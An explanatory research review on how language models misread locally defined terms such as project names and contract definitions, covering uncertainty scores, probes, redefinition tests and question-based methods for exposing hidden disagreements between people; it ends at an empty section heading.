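One test used Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports a confidence score with each answer. Without definitions, this score ranked Jev's errors at 0.64 on the invented vocabularies, 0.66 on Reddit and 0.64 on contracts. With definitions, the figures rose to 0.82, 0.79 and 0.87. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the definitions also changed which questions Jev got wrong. Still, the pattern suggests that Jev's confidence reflects how well its answer fits the text it is given, and is much less sensitive to what that text leaves out.

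Asking a model about the word may work better than asking it about the answer. Wu and Xiao had a model judge whether each term had a special use in the collection it came from. On 79 terms from the invented vocabularies, its judgements separated redefined words from those with their usual meanings almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. But those vocabularies were designed to have sharp contrasts. On real material, the judgements barely predicted which terms' definitions would correct errors. The rank correlation was 0.17 on Reddit and −0.24 on the exchange's documentation, where 1 would be a perfect match in order and 0 no relation.

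### Checking the question instead of the answer

Measured uncertainty can also be misleadingly low when a question is visibly unclear. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) took 539 factual questions and removed the detail that made each one answerable, usually by replacing a name with a vague phrase. It kept only versions in which no reading was clearly more likely than the others. The models almost never asked for the missing detail. They chose one reading and answered consistently, so they appeared less uncertain than they did on ordinary questions they got wrong. Mixing these questions with clear ones made all 16 measures of uncertainty worse at identifying bad responses.

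The five main models were old, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed a similar decline in a smaller test. "Phoenix" should be harder still, because the calendar assistant has a very strong preferred reading of it, whereas the vague questions had no preferred reading.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes measuring ambiguity from a model's clarifications of a question rather than its answers, because two different readings can lead to the same answer. The model lists possible clarifications, the method groups those that mean the same, and variety among the groups is a sign of ambiguity. For a local sense, however, the problem of the unlisted meaning returns, since a model that has no information about the billing project is unlikely to list it.

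Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, object to having a model restate the question, because the model has to choose a meaning before it can paraphrase. They instead make small mechanical edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym, adding "Hey so" at the front, or changing "who" to "which person", and check whether the model's answers vary. On two sets of text questions and three open models, older methods, including asking the model whether the question was ambiguous, separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.57. The edits scored between 0.50 and 0.65, which is better on the whole but far from reliable.

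Such edits can reveal a choice between readings only if the model is close to choosing differently. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where the competing readings are present in the request's wording, from missing information, where nothing in the request points to the gap. In the second case, a model can silently assume a value and answer with confidence. A local sense concerns meaning, as ambiguity does, but in practice it resembles missing information. "Hey so, reschedule Phoenix to next week" gives no more indication that Phoenix is the billing project than the original wording did.

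### Looking inside the model

A model's internal state may contain signs of a misreading that its answer doesn't show. As the model reads, it computes *activations*, long lists of numbers that represent the text and feed into its later steps. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to recognise patterns in these activations.

Models can show a clear internal sign that they don't know a name. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Before the models began to answer, measures of how widely their activity was spread separated famous names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00. The measures separated famous names from obscure real ones about as well, so they weren't just detecting odd spellings. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, the models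 refused only twice and hedged once.

An internal signal that a word is unfamiliar would help with "FZ", which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised as unknown without saying so in its answer. A developer could use the signal to trigger a question or a search. It should not help with "Phoenix", since the model has seen that name many times. If a Polish company called a project "Warsaw", the same test would presumably show that the model recognises the city, even though the speaker meant the project.

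Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, used probes to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, with 91% to 97% accuracy in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Often a few numbers in the activations, or even one, carried most of the signal. When the researchers adjusted those numbers, the models shifted from answering towards asking or declining to answer.

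That result is striking next to the near-chance scores Chen and colleagues report for asking a model directly. But the ambiguous questions in Zhang and colleagues' study typically lacked a time or place, and the probe was trained on examples of both ambiguous and clear questions. It may have learned to detect whether a question contains such details, which would be useful for a request like "Who is the champion?" It might not help with a request to move Phoenix to next week, which already has a date and sounds complete.

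Probes can also detect wrong answers directly. Tan and colleagues trained them on the activations behind right and wrong answers to factual questions. The probes' AUROCs were 0.86 to 0.96 for errors that varied between attempts, and 0.75 to 0.86 for errors that stayed the same. A measure of variation among the answers did much worse on the repeated errors, scoring 0.36 to 0.54. Adding a second model's activations raised the probes' range on those errors to 0.81 to 0.93.

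A second model helped because the two models rarely made the same repeated error. When one 14-billion-parameter model repeated a mistake on a question, a larger model from another company did the same only 9.6% of the time. This method looks less promising for local senses. Wu and Xiao found that DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 78% of the invented-vocabulary questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. They counted any mistake on the same question, a looser test than Tan and colleagues used. Even so, two models that learned the same default sense would be expected to share errors when neither has seen the definition.

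A probe for wrong facts may also have nothing to detect. "The distributor must report the similar name" is reasonable under the ordinary sense of "trademark". It is false only under a definition the model hasn't seen, so the activations can't contain that definition.

A more modest goal is to find out which sense the model has adopted. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, did this with models that produce both text and images. They copied the activations for one word into a request for a photo and had the model's own image generator draw the result. In one test, each sentence used a word twice in different senses, such as a whiskered seal and a red wax seal. Three of the four models drew the right thing both times for 15 of the 20 words, and the fourth did so for an average of 12.5 words over two orders of the sentence. Ignoring the context would have produced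 about 6 to 8 correct words.

If such a method worked on an assistant's calendar request, it might draw a desert city, and the user would see the mistake before the assistant moved the trip. The user would have to spot it because the picture shows only which sense the model has chosen, not whether the speaker meant it. A reply that mentions Arizona would reveal the same mistake more simply.

### Predicting which questions are hard

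One score in Wu and Xiao's study did predict errors well. They gave each question to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, without the definition, and calculated

R = 1 − p(correct answer)

where *p* is the probability that the small model assigned to the option in the answer key. If it gave only 5% to the correct option, R would be 0.95. The idea is that a default sense strong enough to mislead the small model may mislead larger ones as well.

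On the invented vocabularies, R predicted DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors with an AUROC of 0.85 and GPT-6-astra's with 0.81. For the contracts, Wu and Xiao sorted the questions into five groups by R and had GPT-5.6-terra answer 300 from each. The model got 1% of the answers wrong in the lowest group and 52% in the highest. The "Trademarks" question had a higher R than 99.7% of the others.

Most of this success depends on knowing the correct answer. Without it, Wu and Xiao could use only the small model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability of its most likely option. On redefined common words, that measure scored 0.54 for DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors and 0.52 for GPT-6-astra's. An assistant handling a live request doesn't have the correct answer. To calculate R for "Move Phoenix to next week", somebody would have to tell the software that Phoenix is the project, and they could simply tell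 the assistant instead.

R mostly measures how hard a question is and isn't specific to local senses. It ranked DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors even better, at 0.92, when words had their usual meaning. R is useful for building tests. The two groups of contract questions with the highest R contained 23% of the questions and about 66% of the estimated errors, so a company checking an assistant against its own contracts could start with high-R questions.

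### What repairs the errors

If the model's own signals can't show when a definition is missing, the remaining option is to always supply one. Wu and Xiao compared three ways of doing this on the 761 questions about invented vocabularies. The *source definition* was the original wording. A *drafted gloss* was an explanation that a model wrote from the source. In the third method, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote its own explanation of the term, given the general field but not the source.

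| Text added to the question | Accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | – | – |
| Source definition | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| Drafted gloss | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
| The model's own explanation | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

The model's own explanation changed many answers, but it made almost as many worse as it made better. Telling an assistant to define its terms before it answers is therefore unlikely to help with local senses, and may only make a wrong reading sound more considered.

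Part of the improvement from the source could have come from matching words. In many questions, the correct option shared more words with the definition than the other options did, so a model could have picked it without understanding either. Wu and Xiao looked separately at 180 questions where none of the three texts gave this clue. The source evidently contributed more than matching words, because accuracy on these questions still rose from 62% without any text to 91% with the source definition. It was 88% with the drafted gloss and 54% with the model's own explanation.

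Contracts were harder. On 1,500 questions, adding the contract's definition raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. It corrected 163 of the 320 errors but introduced 83 new ones. In a separate set of 671 contract questions, the original definition raised accuracy from 77% to 98%. Wu and Xiao built the two sets differently, and the larger one asked about particular uses of a term in the contract. A definition seems to be enough to answer questions about its own content, but applying it to a clause can require other parts of the document. In one case, the answer depended on a redacted exhibit.

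The definition also has to reach the model, and Wu and Xiao's retrieval systems usually failed to find it. Accuracy on 1,200 contract questions rose from 82% to 88% when software recognised the defined terms in a question and added all their definitions to the retrieved passages. This method needs no warning from the model, but it requires a written list of definitions.

It isn't clear how often this matters in ordinary work. When Wu and Xiao added definitions to two public contract-reading tests that weren't designed around definitions, scores changed by at most about one percentage point.

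Even with the contract definitions in view, 157 errors remained. A model classified them by cause. In the largest group, 53 errors, the word's usual meaning appeared to have prevailed over the definition. The model attributed another 39 to faulty questions and 35 to missing links with other parts of the contract. Nobody has verified these labels, but if they are roughly right, a model can read a definition and still answer in the usual sense.

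## Does a model keep to a local meaning once it is told?

Writing a definition down in advance or asking the user for it helps only if the model then applies it in the right places. Suppose a user tells an assistant that Phoenix is the billing project. An hour later they ask what Phoenix has spent this quarter, and then ask for a hotel near the airport in Phoenix. The assistant should use the local sense for the first request and the default sense for the second. It can fail by slipping back to the default sense when the user means the project, or by using the local sense when the user means the city.

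### From π to current models

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that offered money for tasks that language models do worse at as they get larger. One of the 11 winning tasks, Redefine, is a well-known test of whether models slip back to a term's usual meaning. It has 1,244 short questions. A typical one tells the model to redefine π as 462 and then asks for the first digit of π. The model has to choose between 4, which follows the new definition, and 3, which follows the usual one.

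People find it easy to keep to a local meaning, and the contractors who checked a sample of the test questions agreed with every answer in the key. Models of the time had more difficulty, and in every family that McKenzie and colleagues tested, the largest model scored lower than the smallest. In more than half of the families, the largest did no better than guessing. Their explanation is that larger models had learned the usual meanings more firmly from their training text and so relied less on the prompt.

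Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found the same decline in Google's PaLM models, from 71.5% with 1 billion parameters to 44.1% with 540 billion. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised the largest model's score to about 69%, and including the example's reasoning raised it to 71%. This removed the decline, but 71% is still a poor score when guessing gets half the answers right.

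The best current models rarely have this trouble. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reported that longer reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on Redefine and left that of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini roughly unchanged. In Wu and Xiao's tests, GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, though the inexpensive DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. When they removed the redefinitions, the two GPT models gave the usual answer about 98% of the time, so the models were evidently responding to the definitions and not just recalling answers from a public dataset.

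However, Redefine is about as easy as such a test can be. The definition comes immediately before the question, so nothing in between uses π in its usual sense, and the model chooses between only two answers.

### Interference behind a correct answer

A model can give the right answer while a word's usual meaning still makes a wrong answer more likely than it should be. To measure this, *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) borrows the logic of the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in and are slower when the word names another colour, such as "red" in blue ink.

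In one of Wang's prompts, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to use only that glossary to name a word related to "doctor". The correct answer is "forest". The lure is "hospital", which goes with the usual meaning. The score for a prompt *x* compares the probabilities of the two:

S(x) = log P(forest | x) − log P(hospital | x)

A model might prefer one of these answers for reasons that have nothing to do with doctors. Wang therefore wrote neutral prompts that replace "doctor" with a word that has few associations, such as "class", and leave both answers the same. The interference, Δ, is how much lower the score is with the familiar word:

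Δ = average S(neutral prompts) − S(conflict prompt)

With Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, the "doctor" prompt scored 8.03 and six neutral prompts averaged 16.64, so the interference was 8.61. These scores are natural logarithms, so "forest" was about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital" with "doctor" and about 17 million times as likely with a neutral word. A test that only counted right answers would have missed the interference, because "forest" was still the more likely answer with "doctor".

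That item is an extreme case. Wang tested 176 redefinitions, each in four wordings, on 11 versions of open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 across the 11 versions, which means it reduced the odds in favour of the new meaning by a factor of between 4 and 15. About a fifth of the individual prompts showed no interference. Interference also depended on the kind of redefinition.

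| Kind of redefinition | Example | Lure | Average interference | Odds divided by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | "tiny" | 1.16 | 3 |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" | "sewing" | 2.54 | 13 |
| Another existing sense or name | "jaguar" means "car" | "animal" | 2.66 | 14 |
| Arbitrary | "apple" means "river" | "fruit" | 3.97 | 53 |

Project names are closest to the arbitrary kind, since nothing about the city suggests billing.

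Wang also asked each model for a word related to "doctor" with no glossary, to see how strongly it preferred "hospital" to "forest" in ordinary use. A stronger preference went with more interference, except among the opposites, which showed no clear link, perhaps because those prompts asked for a synonym instead of a related word. For arbitrary redefinitions, each extra point of preference on the logarithmic scale went with about 0.2 points more interference. If the pattern holds for names, a project called Phoenix should cause more interference than one named after a little-known village.

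### Where the new meaning gets lost

In a further experiment, Wang used *activation patching* to find out which parts of a model's processing affect its answer. The researcher runs the model on a neutral prompt, saves its activations at certain words, and copies them into the same positions while the model processes the conflict prompt. If the answer changes, the copied activations affect it. Wang tested five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on prompts that redefine a word as its opposite.

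Wang copied activations from a neutral prompt at three places. In a prompt where "small" means "big", for example, these are "small" in the definition, "big" in the definition, and "small" in the later question. Copying all three restored 92% to 106% of the advantage that the new meaning had lost. The best two, always the two occurrences of "small", restored 59% to 89%. This is not very surprising, because the neutral prompt has a different word in those places, so copying its activations is close to swapping the word itself.

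The result for "big" is more informative, since that word appears in both prompts. When Wang took the activations for "big" from an unrelated prompt, recovery fell in all 142 cases. The usual answer became less likely in these failed attempts too, but the drop was even larger for the new answer. So weakening the usual sense isn't enough if the new sense also weakens. The unrelated prompts generally defined their words differently, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model had lost the link between "small" and "big" or just the word "big".

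### One later sentence can undo a definition

In real documents, other text usually comes between a definition and the passage that depends on it. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested the effect of a single intervening sentence. They used one open model from 2024, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and 870 word pairs made from 30 common words.

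They first checked that a definition works by itself. In the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray ...", a natural next word is "mouse". When told to interpret "letter" as "mouse", the model tended to write "letter" instead. Across all the word pairs, the average probability of the substitute word rose from 0% to 59%, and that of the usual word fell from 18% to 2%.

The researchers then added a sentence between the instruction and the question, without saying that it related to either. The table shows the four kinds of sentence, with simplified examples.

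| Sentence after "interpret 'letter' as 'mouse'" | How it uses the word | What happened to the instruction's effect |
|---|---|---|
| "The letter eats crumbs" | "Letter" for a mouse, as instructed | Almost unchanged |
| "The letter came by post" | "Letter" in its usual sense | Weaker |
| "The mouse eats crumbs" | "Mouse" in its usual sense | Reversed |
| "She posted the mouse" | "Mouse" for a letter, the opposite of the instruction | Reversed |

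In the last two cases, "mouse" became the more likely word again. The researchers tried four other wordings of the instruction on 56 of the pairs and found a similar pattern.

The model may not have been wrong to change its answer. The instruction covered how to read "letter", but the test measured which word the model wrote. Someone who has agreed to read "letter" as "mouse" might still write "mouse" for the animal, and "The mouse eats crumbs" is some evidence that the other person does the same. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge this difference between reading and writing. They also note that models tend to repeat words that have just appeared, which would favour "mouse" in both reversals. But repetition can't explain all the results, because "The letter came by post" made "letter" less likely.

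A team might define Phoenix at the top of a planning document, then two pages later mention flights to Phoenix for the sales conference. If a larger model behaved like this one, that ordinary sentence could weaken the definition for everything after it.

### Learning a local sense from usage

Most teams never define their project names. They write "Phoenix slipped again" and leave newcomers to work out the meaning. Goworek and Dubossarsky's results suggest that one message like this may teach a model very little. Without an instruction, "The letter eats crumbs" barely changed what the model wrote, although the same kind of sentence could reverse a definition. The probability of "mouse" rose by about 5 percentage points, and the probability of "letter" hardly rose.

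Still, a letter that eats crumbs could be a joke or a typing error, and a sensible reader wouldn't conclude much from it either. X-SYNTH inferred the meaning of "FZ" from a team's history, which contains many uses of a name that make sense together.

Enough examples can change how a model represents a familiar word. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed common words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid. Without showing Llama-3.1-8B the grid, they gave it a long list of words produced by stepping from one square to a neighbouring one. A word's new "meaning" here is only its position among the others. As the list grew, the model's activations for the words came to match the layout of the grid, and soon afterwards its predictions of the next word improved sharply.

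The old associations were harder to displace when the words already had a familiar order. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with the days of the week, arranged in a shuffled order around a ring. The usual order from Monday to Sunday remained the most prominent pattern in the activations, and the new order appeared only in less prominent ones. The model still predicted the next day correctly once it had seen enough examples. This fits Wang's finding that a usual meaning can persist alongside a correct answer.

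A model can represent a new meaning and still fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of list to four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models reliably named a neighbouring word when they only had to continue the list. They struggled when the list was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, although their activations matched the grid just as well.

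In a harder task, the models saw examples that paired each word with, say, the one two squares below it, and had to apply the same rule to a new word. On a grid of 16 words, they were right about 40% of the time. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some scored above 75%. Lepori and colleagues describe the meanings learned from the list as largely "inert", in that the model has encoded them but can't use them elsewhere.

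Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models that were retested with the coordinates got almost everything right. Stating the meaning helped far more than showing the model many uses of the word, though newer models may well do better, and a position on a hidden grid is a strange sort of meaning.

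This gives some support for writing definitions down, even when the evidence for them is already in the context window. A developer could also have the model infer what "Phoenix" means from the team's messages, write down the definition, and use it to answer requests. But that definition may be wrong, and models do not easily disregard a definition once it is in the context window.

### A supplied meaning is hard to ignore

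In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) had nine models translate Mandarin sentences into English after the prompt gave a familiar noun a new meaning. For example, the Mandarin word for "programmer" might now mean "apple". Some sentences suited the usual meaning, such as one about becoming a programmer years after graduating, while others suited the new meaning, such as the sentence about ripeness that gave the paper its title.

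Across all conditions, 75% of the translations used the new meaning and 19% used the usual one. The models used the new meaning less often for common Mandarin words (71%) than for rare ones (79%), which agrees with Wang's result on strong associations. How the prompt introduced the new meaning also made a difference.

| How the prompt introduced the new meaning | Translations that used it |
|---|---|
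| With an instruction to ignore any new rule | 60% |
| As a rule in a language game | 72% |
| As usage in a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 78% |
| As a bare dictionary entry | 82% |
| With an instruction to use it even against standard Mandarin | 84% |

In the first row, seven of the nine models used the new meaning in most of their translations even after the prompt had told them to ignore it. In a second experiment, both meanings fitted the sentence, as when "car" became "bus" in a sentence about reaching a destination. The models still used the new meaning 63% of the time when told to ignore it, so they were not simply avoiding absurd sentences.

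The instruction to ignore the new meaning was clear enough to follow, although its wording might have confused some models. The prompt told the model to ignore "any newly created lexical rule" and then simply stated that one word meant another, so a model might not have recognised the second statement as the rule in question. With its reasoning switched on, however, GPT-5.5 never used the forbidden meaning, and it still used the new meaning more than 99% of the time under the other four introductions. With reasoning switched off, it used the forbidden meaning in 2% of the sentences that suited the usual meaning and 56% of those that suited the new one.

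Reasoning had the opposite effect on two Qwen3 models. Their overall use of the new meaning rose from 57% and 88% to about 99% or more, so they almost always used it even when told not to. DeepSeek-LLM-7B, the other model that usually avoided the forbidden meaning, seldom adopted new meanings under any instruction, so its result is weak evidence that it was following instructions.

Wu and colleagues also replaced "means" with "may mean", and use of the new meaning fell from 75% to 57% overall. It fell from 64% to 39% in sentences that suited the usual meaning, but only from 86% to 75% in sentences that suited the new one, so the tentative wording made the models give more weight to the sentence itself. This could be useful for an assistant's memory, which may hold definitions that are out of date or that the user never agreed to. Recording that "the usual people" *may* mean the design team,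 rather than that it does, should make the assistant give more weight to later evidence.

Five copies of a definition in a row had slightly less effect than one. Putting one copy before the task and another after the sentence raised use of the new meaning to 87%, compared with 75% for two copies side by side. But this arrangement also raised use of the new meaning from 62% to 78% when the prompt included an instruction to ignore the definition. For translation, the researchers favour leaving out entries known to be unsuitable, because they may affect the result even with a warning.

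### Why the results differ

Larger models did worse on Redefine in 2022, but in the translation study the larger model of each pair adopted the supplied meaning more often. Size alone can't explain both results. Most models in the 2022 contest were trained only to continue text, whereas those in the translation study were also trained to follow instructions. Wang found less interference in models with instruction training, and also somewhat less in larger models. But instruction training did not reliably prevent the problem in 2022. In another contest task, which asked models to copy text without correcting its mistakes, performance fell more sharply with size in models that had this training.

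Near-perfect scores on Redefine are also compatible with Wang's interference. Redefine counts correct answers, and the correct answer "forest" was still by far the likelier one after its lead over "hospital" had shrunk. A smaller lead should matter mainly when something else reduces it further, such as a conflicting sentence, a tentative definition or a difficult question. That may partly explain why GPT-5.6-terra scored 95% on Redefine, while in Wu and Xiao's contract tests the definitions fixed only about half of the errors, though some of those questions were faulty. Nobody has reported Wang's measure for a model like GPT-5.6-terra, so it is uncertain how much interference remains in the strongest models.

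The studies also differ in what they count as success. Wang argues that a definition settles a word's meaning wherever it applies, so it shouldn't be weighed against the word's usual meaning like ordinary evidence. That seems right for a contract. If the agreement limits "Trademarks" to the names in an exhibit, ordinary usage shouldn't widen the term. In conversation, though, people can define a word and still use it in its usual sense. A user who has defined Phoenix as the billing project might later ask for a hotel near the Phoenix airport. They plainly mean the city, but they haven't withdrawn the definition. An assistant should let later words affect its reading without abandoning the definition after a single mention of the city.

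The assistant therefore needs to know both what the word means and where that meaning applies. A glossary entry could help by stating both, for example "Phoenix: the billing project, except in travel plans". The experiments here don't show how well that would work, because each scores one use of a word at a time. A more direct test would put the Phoenix project and the trip to Phoenix in the same calendar, define the word once, and then mix requests about both over a long conversation.

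## Can questions expose a difference that neither side has noticed?

An assistant can keep to the local sense of "Phoenix" only if somebody has realised that the name needs explaining, and sometimes nobody has. In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a technical lead who tells an engineer to "Go learn Torch before debugging it". The engineer agrees and spends a week preparing with PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks. The lead meant Torch, an older library used with the programming language Lua, because the client's code still depends on it.

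Neither of them knew about the difference, or they would have mentioned it. If asked "Do we agree about Torch?", both would have sincerely said yes. An observer would miss the difference too, because the transcript contains no hesitation, contradiction or correction. Liu and colleagues call this an *illusion of alignment*, where "alignment" means agreement among the people talking. A *hidden disagreement* remains after the conversation.

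In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026) classify differences in interpretation by who has noticed them. They used the map conversations from *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, in which a speaker might say "go to the parked van" when their own map shows two vans and the listener's shows only one. The conversations were already labelled with how each person interpreted an expression, and they added labels for what each believed about the other's interpretation. When the two interpretations differ, both people may have noticed, or only one, or neither. Someone has a reason to speak up unless neither has noticed.

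GPT-5 inferred what each person believed about the other. The method found 65% of the misunderstandings in the test conversations when it used these inferences, and 26% when it didn't. A detector therefore seems to need some idea of what each side takes for granted about the other. But GPT-5 had the maps and could use corrections from later in the conversation, and an assistant in the middle of a conversation has neither.

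### Asking each person separately

Liu and colleagues get around the puzzle by asking people what they will do or what they meant, instead of whether they agree. The method has four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript and a short public profile of each participant, and writes a few multiple-choice questions about points on which they seem to agree.
2. Each participant answers alone, according to their own understanding of the conversation.
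3. Software compares the answers. If two people chose different options, they may have a hidden disagreement.
4. The participants discard questions where the difference is trivial, came up openly in the conversation, or repeats an earlier question. In the automated tests, a judge model does this.

In the Torch conversation, one question might be whether the engineer will study Lua Torch or PyTorch. Either person could answer it without suspecting a problem.

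With fixed options, a difference in meaning shows up as two different letters. If people replied in their own words, somebody would have to decide whether "the Torch codebase" and "Torch, the current version" meant the same thing, which is the judgement that went wrong in the first place.

### Conversations with planted disagreements

Real transcripts have no list of the differences that nobody noticed, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 invent conversations around known differences. The model created two coworkers, gave each private goals and unstated assumptions, and planted two to four differences between them, at least one of which had to concern a shared term. It then wrote a meeting in which both used the same phrases and never explained what they meant. The dataset, IoA-Suite, has 1,200 conversations for training, 120 for validation and 300 for testing. They cover planning, troubleshooting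 and other kinds of meeting in six fields, including medicine, law and software engineering.

In one of them, Nina, a product manager, and Leo, a data scientist, discuss software that flags suspicious trading. They agree to "refresh the graph" that links the trades. Nina expects the existing program to run again on recent data, while Leo plans to change how the program builds the graph. One successful question was about what each had assumed the refresh would do, and they chose different options.

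In these tests, Gemini-3-Flash plays each participant and answers the questions with access to that person's private goals, assumptions and thoughts. When the answers differ, GPT-5.4 judges whether they reveal a genuine hidden disagreement and, if so, whether it was planted. *Precision* is the share of questions that reveal a planted difference, excluding the few that reveal a genuine but unplanted one. *Recall* is the share of planted differences that the questions reveal, and F1 combines the two.

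The table compares this method with *direct prompting*, in which a model reads the transcript and lists suspected disagreements. The last column shows the results when the question-writing model could also read each participant's private goals and assumptions.

| Model | F1, direct prompting | F1, questions | F1, questions with private context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2% | 49.5% | 82.0% |
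| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 43.0% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.0% | 42.9% | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3% | 28.0% | 75.8% |

All nine models that Liu and colleagues tested did better with questions, by 13.5 points on average, which makes sense because the answers add information that the transcript lacks. Even so, the best score for any model that relied on prompting alone was 49.5%, from GPT-5.4. Its questions revealed 58% of the planted differences, and fewer than half of them succeeded.

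GPT-5.4 wrote the private assumptions in the same step as the planted differences, so reading the assumptions probably revealed many of the answers. This makes the jump in the last column less surprising, but the jump still shows that even Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could write good questions once it knew how two people's ideas differed. The models lacked that knowledge, just as the models in Wu and Xiao's tests lacked the definition.

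The scores depend heavily on models. GPT-5.4 wrote the conversations, judged the results and was also one of the models under test. Two doctoral students checked 60 of the conversations and rated how well the disagreements were hidden, giving an average of 2.45 out of 3, a little below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2.77. The simulated participants were consistent in a sample of conversations, where about 97% of their answers to a question matched their most common one. That doesn't establish that people in the same position would answer the same way.

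### Why looking for ambiguous words does poorly

A simpler approach would be to pick out the ambiguous words in a transcript and ask about those. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of this. In the first, a program chose the four phrases with the most senses in WordNet, a dictionary database, and GPT-5.4 scored 2.2% by writing questions about them. In the second, a model chose the four expressions it judged most open to different interpretations, and GPT-5.4 scored 9.7%, compared with 49.5% when it could ask about anything.

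A dictionary is a poor guide because it omits most local senses. The second result is more puzzling, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.9% with the same instructions, only about three points below its usual score. The two models chose similar expressions, and 44% of GPT-5.4's choices and 50% of Gemini's matched the planted differences. GPT-5.4 did worse mainly because it tended to list general senses of a word, so both participants' meanings fell under one option. Asking whether "Torch" means a software library or a light source would have the same fault, because the lead and the engineer would both choose the library.

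A question about the right phrase can also miss the difference when the model isn't looking for ambiguous words. In another test conversation, Nina and Daniel agree on an "internal pilot" for an investment strategy. Nina means a simulated portfolio with no real money in it, and Daniel means an account that invests the firm's own money. GPT-5.4 asked what the pilot would produce first, and both chose "A seeded model portfolio or shadow strategy", which is loose enough to cover either meaning. The model therefore has to find the doubtful word and also guess how two people's meanings are likely to differ.

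Many hidden disagreements aren't about what a term means. Liu and colleagues classified the planted differences by type, along with those that people confirmed in the study of real meetings described below.

| What people differ over | Test conversations | Real meetings |
|---|---|---|
| What a term means (definitional) | 24.2% | 18.1% |
| Which particular thing they are referring to | 15.8% | 2.6% |
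| The standard for judging whether a goal is met | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| What a task includes | 18.2% | 16.4% |
| Knowledge or decisions that one person takes for granted | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| The method or plan for doing the work | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| Other | 0.2% | 2.6% |

The 24.2% share for definitional differences is weak evidence of how common they are in practice. Conversations in the sample that the students checked averaged four planted differences, and GPT-5.4 had instructions to make at least one of them definitional, so the instructions alone would produce a share of about a quarter. The figure from real meetings is more informative, although it covers only the disagreements that the detectors found.

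The narrow category also leaves out some local senses. Two managers who count "qualified opportunities" by different rules could appear in the table as differing over a standard, and an assistant that takes Phoenix to be the city has arguably mistaken what the user is referring to. Differences over reference were the hardest to reveal in the tests. GPT-5.4 revealed only 36% of the planted ones, compared with 62% of those over the meaning of a term.

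### Training a small model to ask

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to write better questions, producing IoA-Prober-8B. They first trained it to imitate questions that GPT-5.4 had written for 300 of the training conversations, leaving out the unsuccessful ones. They then used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. For each of the 1,200 training conversations, the model wrote five sets of questions, and simulated participants answered them. The reward for each set was an F1 score based on a judge model's verdicts.

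| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 31.3% |
| Imitation only, on all 1,200 conversations | 38.1% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4's unsuccessful questions left in | 43.8% |
| Both, with the unsuccessful questions removed | 51.8% |

Reinforcement learning did little by itself, because an untrained model rarely wrote questions good enough to learn from. Training the model to imitate example questions first helped. Removing the unsuccessful examples helped only when reinforcement learning followed. Without that step, a model trained to imitate only the successful questions was cautious. It averaged about two questions per conversation, missed most of the differences and scored 26.6%.

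The trained model's lead over GPT-5.4, 51.8% to 49.5%, could easily be due to chance, but matching a much larger model is a considerable improvement for a model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 still revealed more of the differences over the meaning of a term, 62% compared with the trained model's 49%.

Training also made the model repeat itself more. The share of its unsuccessful questions that covered the same disagreement as an earlier one rose from 2% to 24%. Of the 1,336 questions it asked about the test conversations, 652 revealed nothing new. Simulated participants and a judge model supplied its reward, so it might have learned patterns in their responses instead of how people misunderstand each other.

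### Eighteen real meetings

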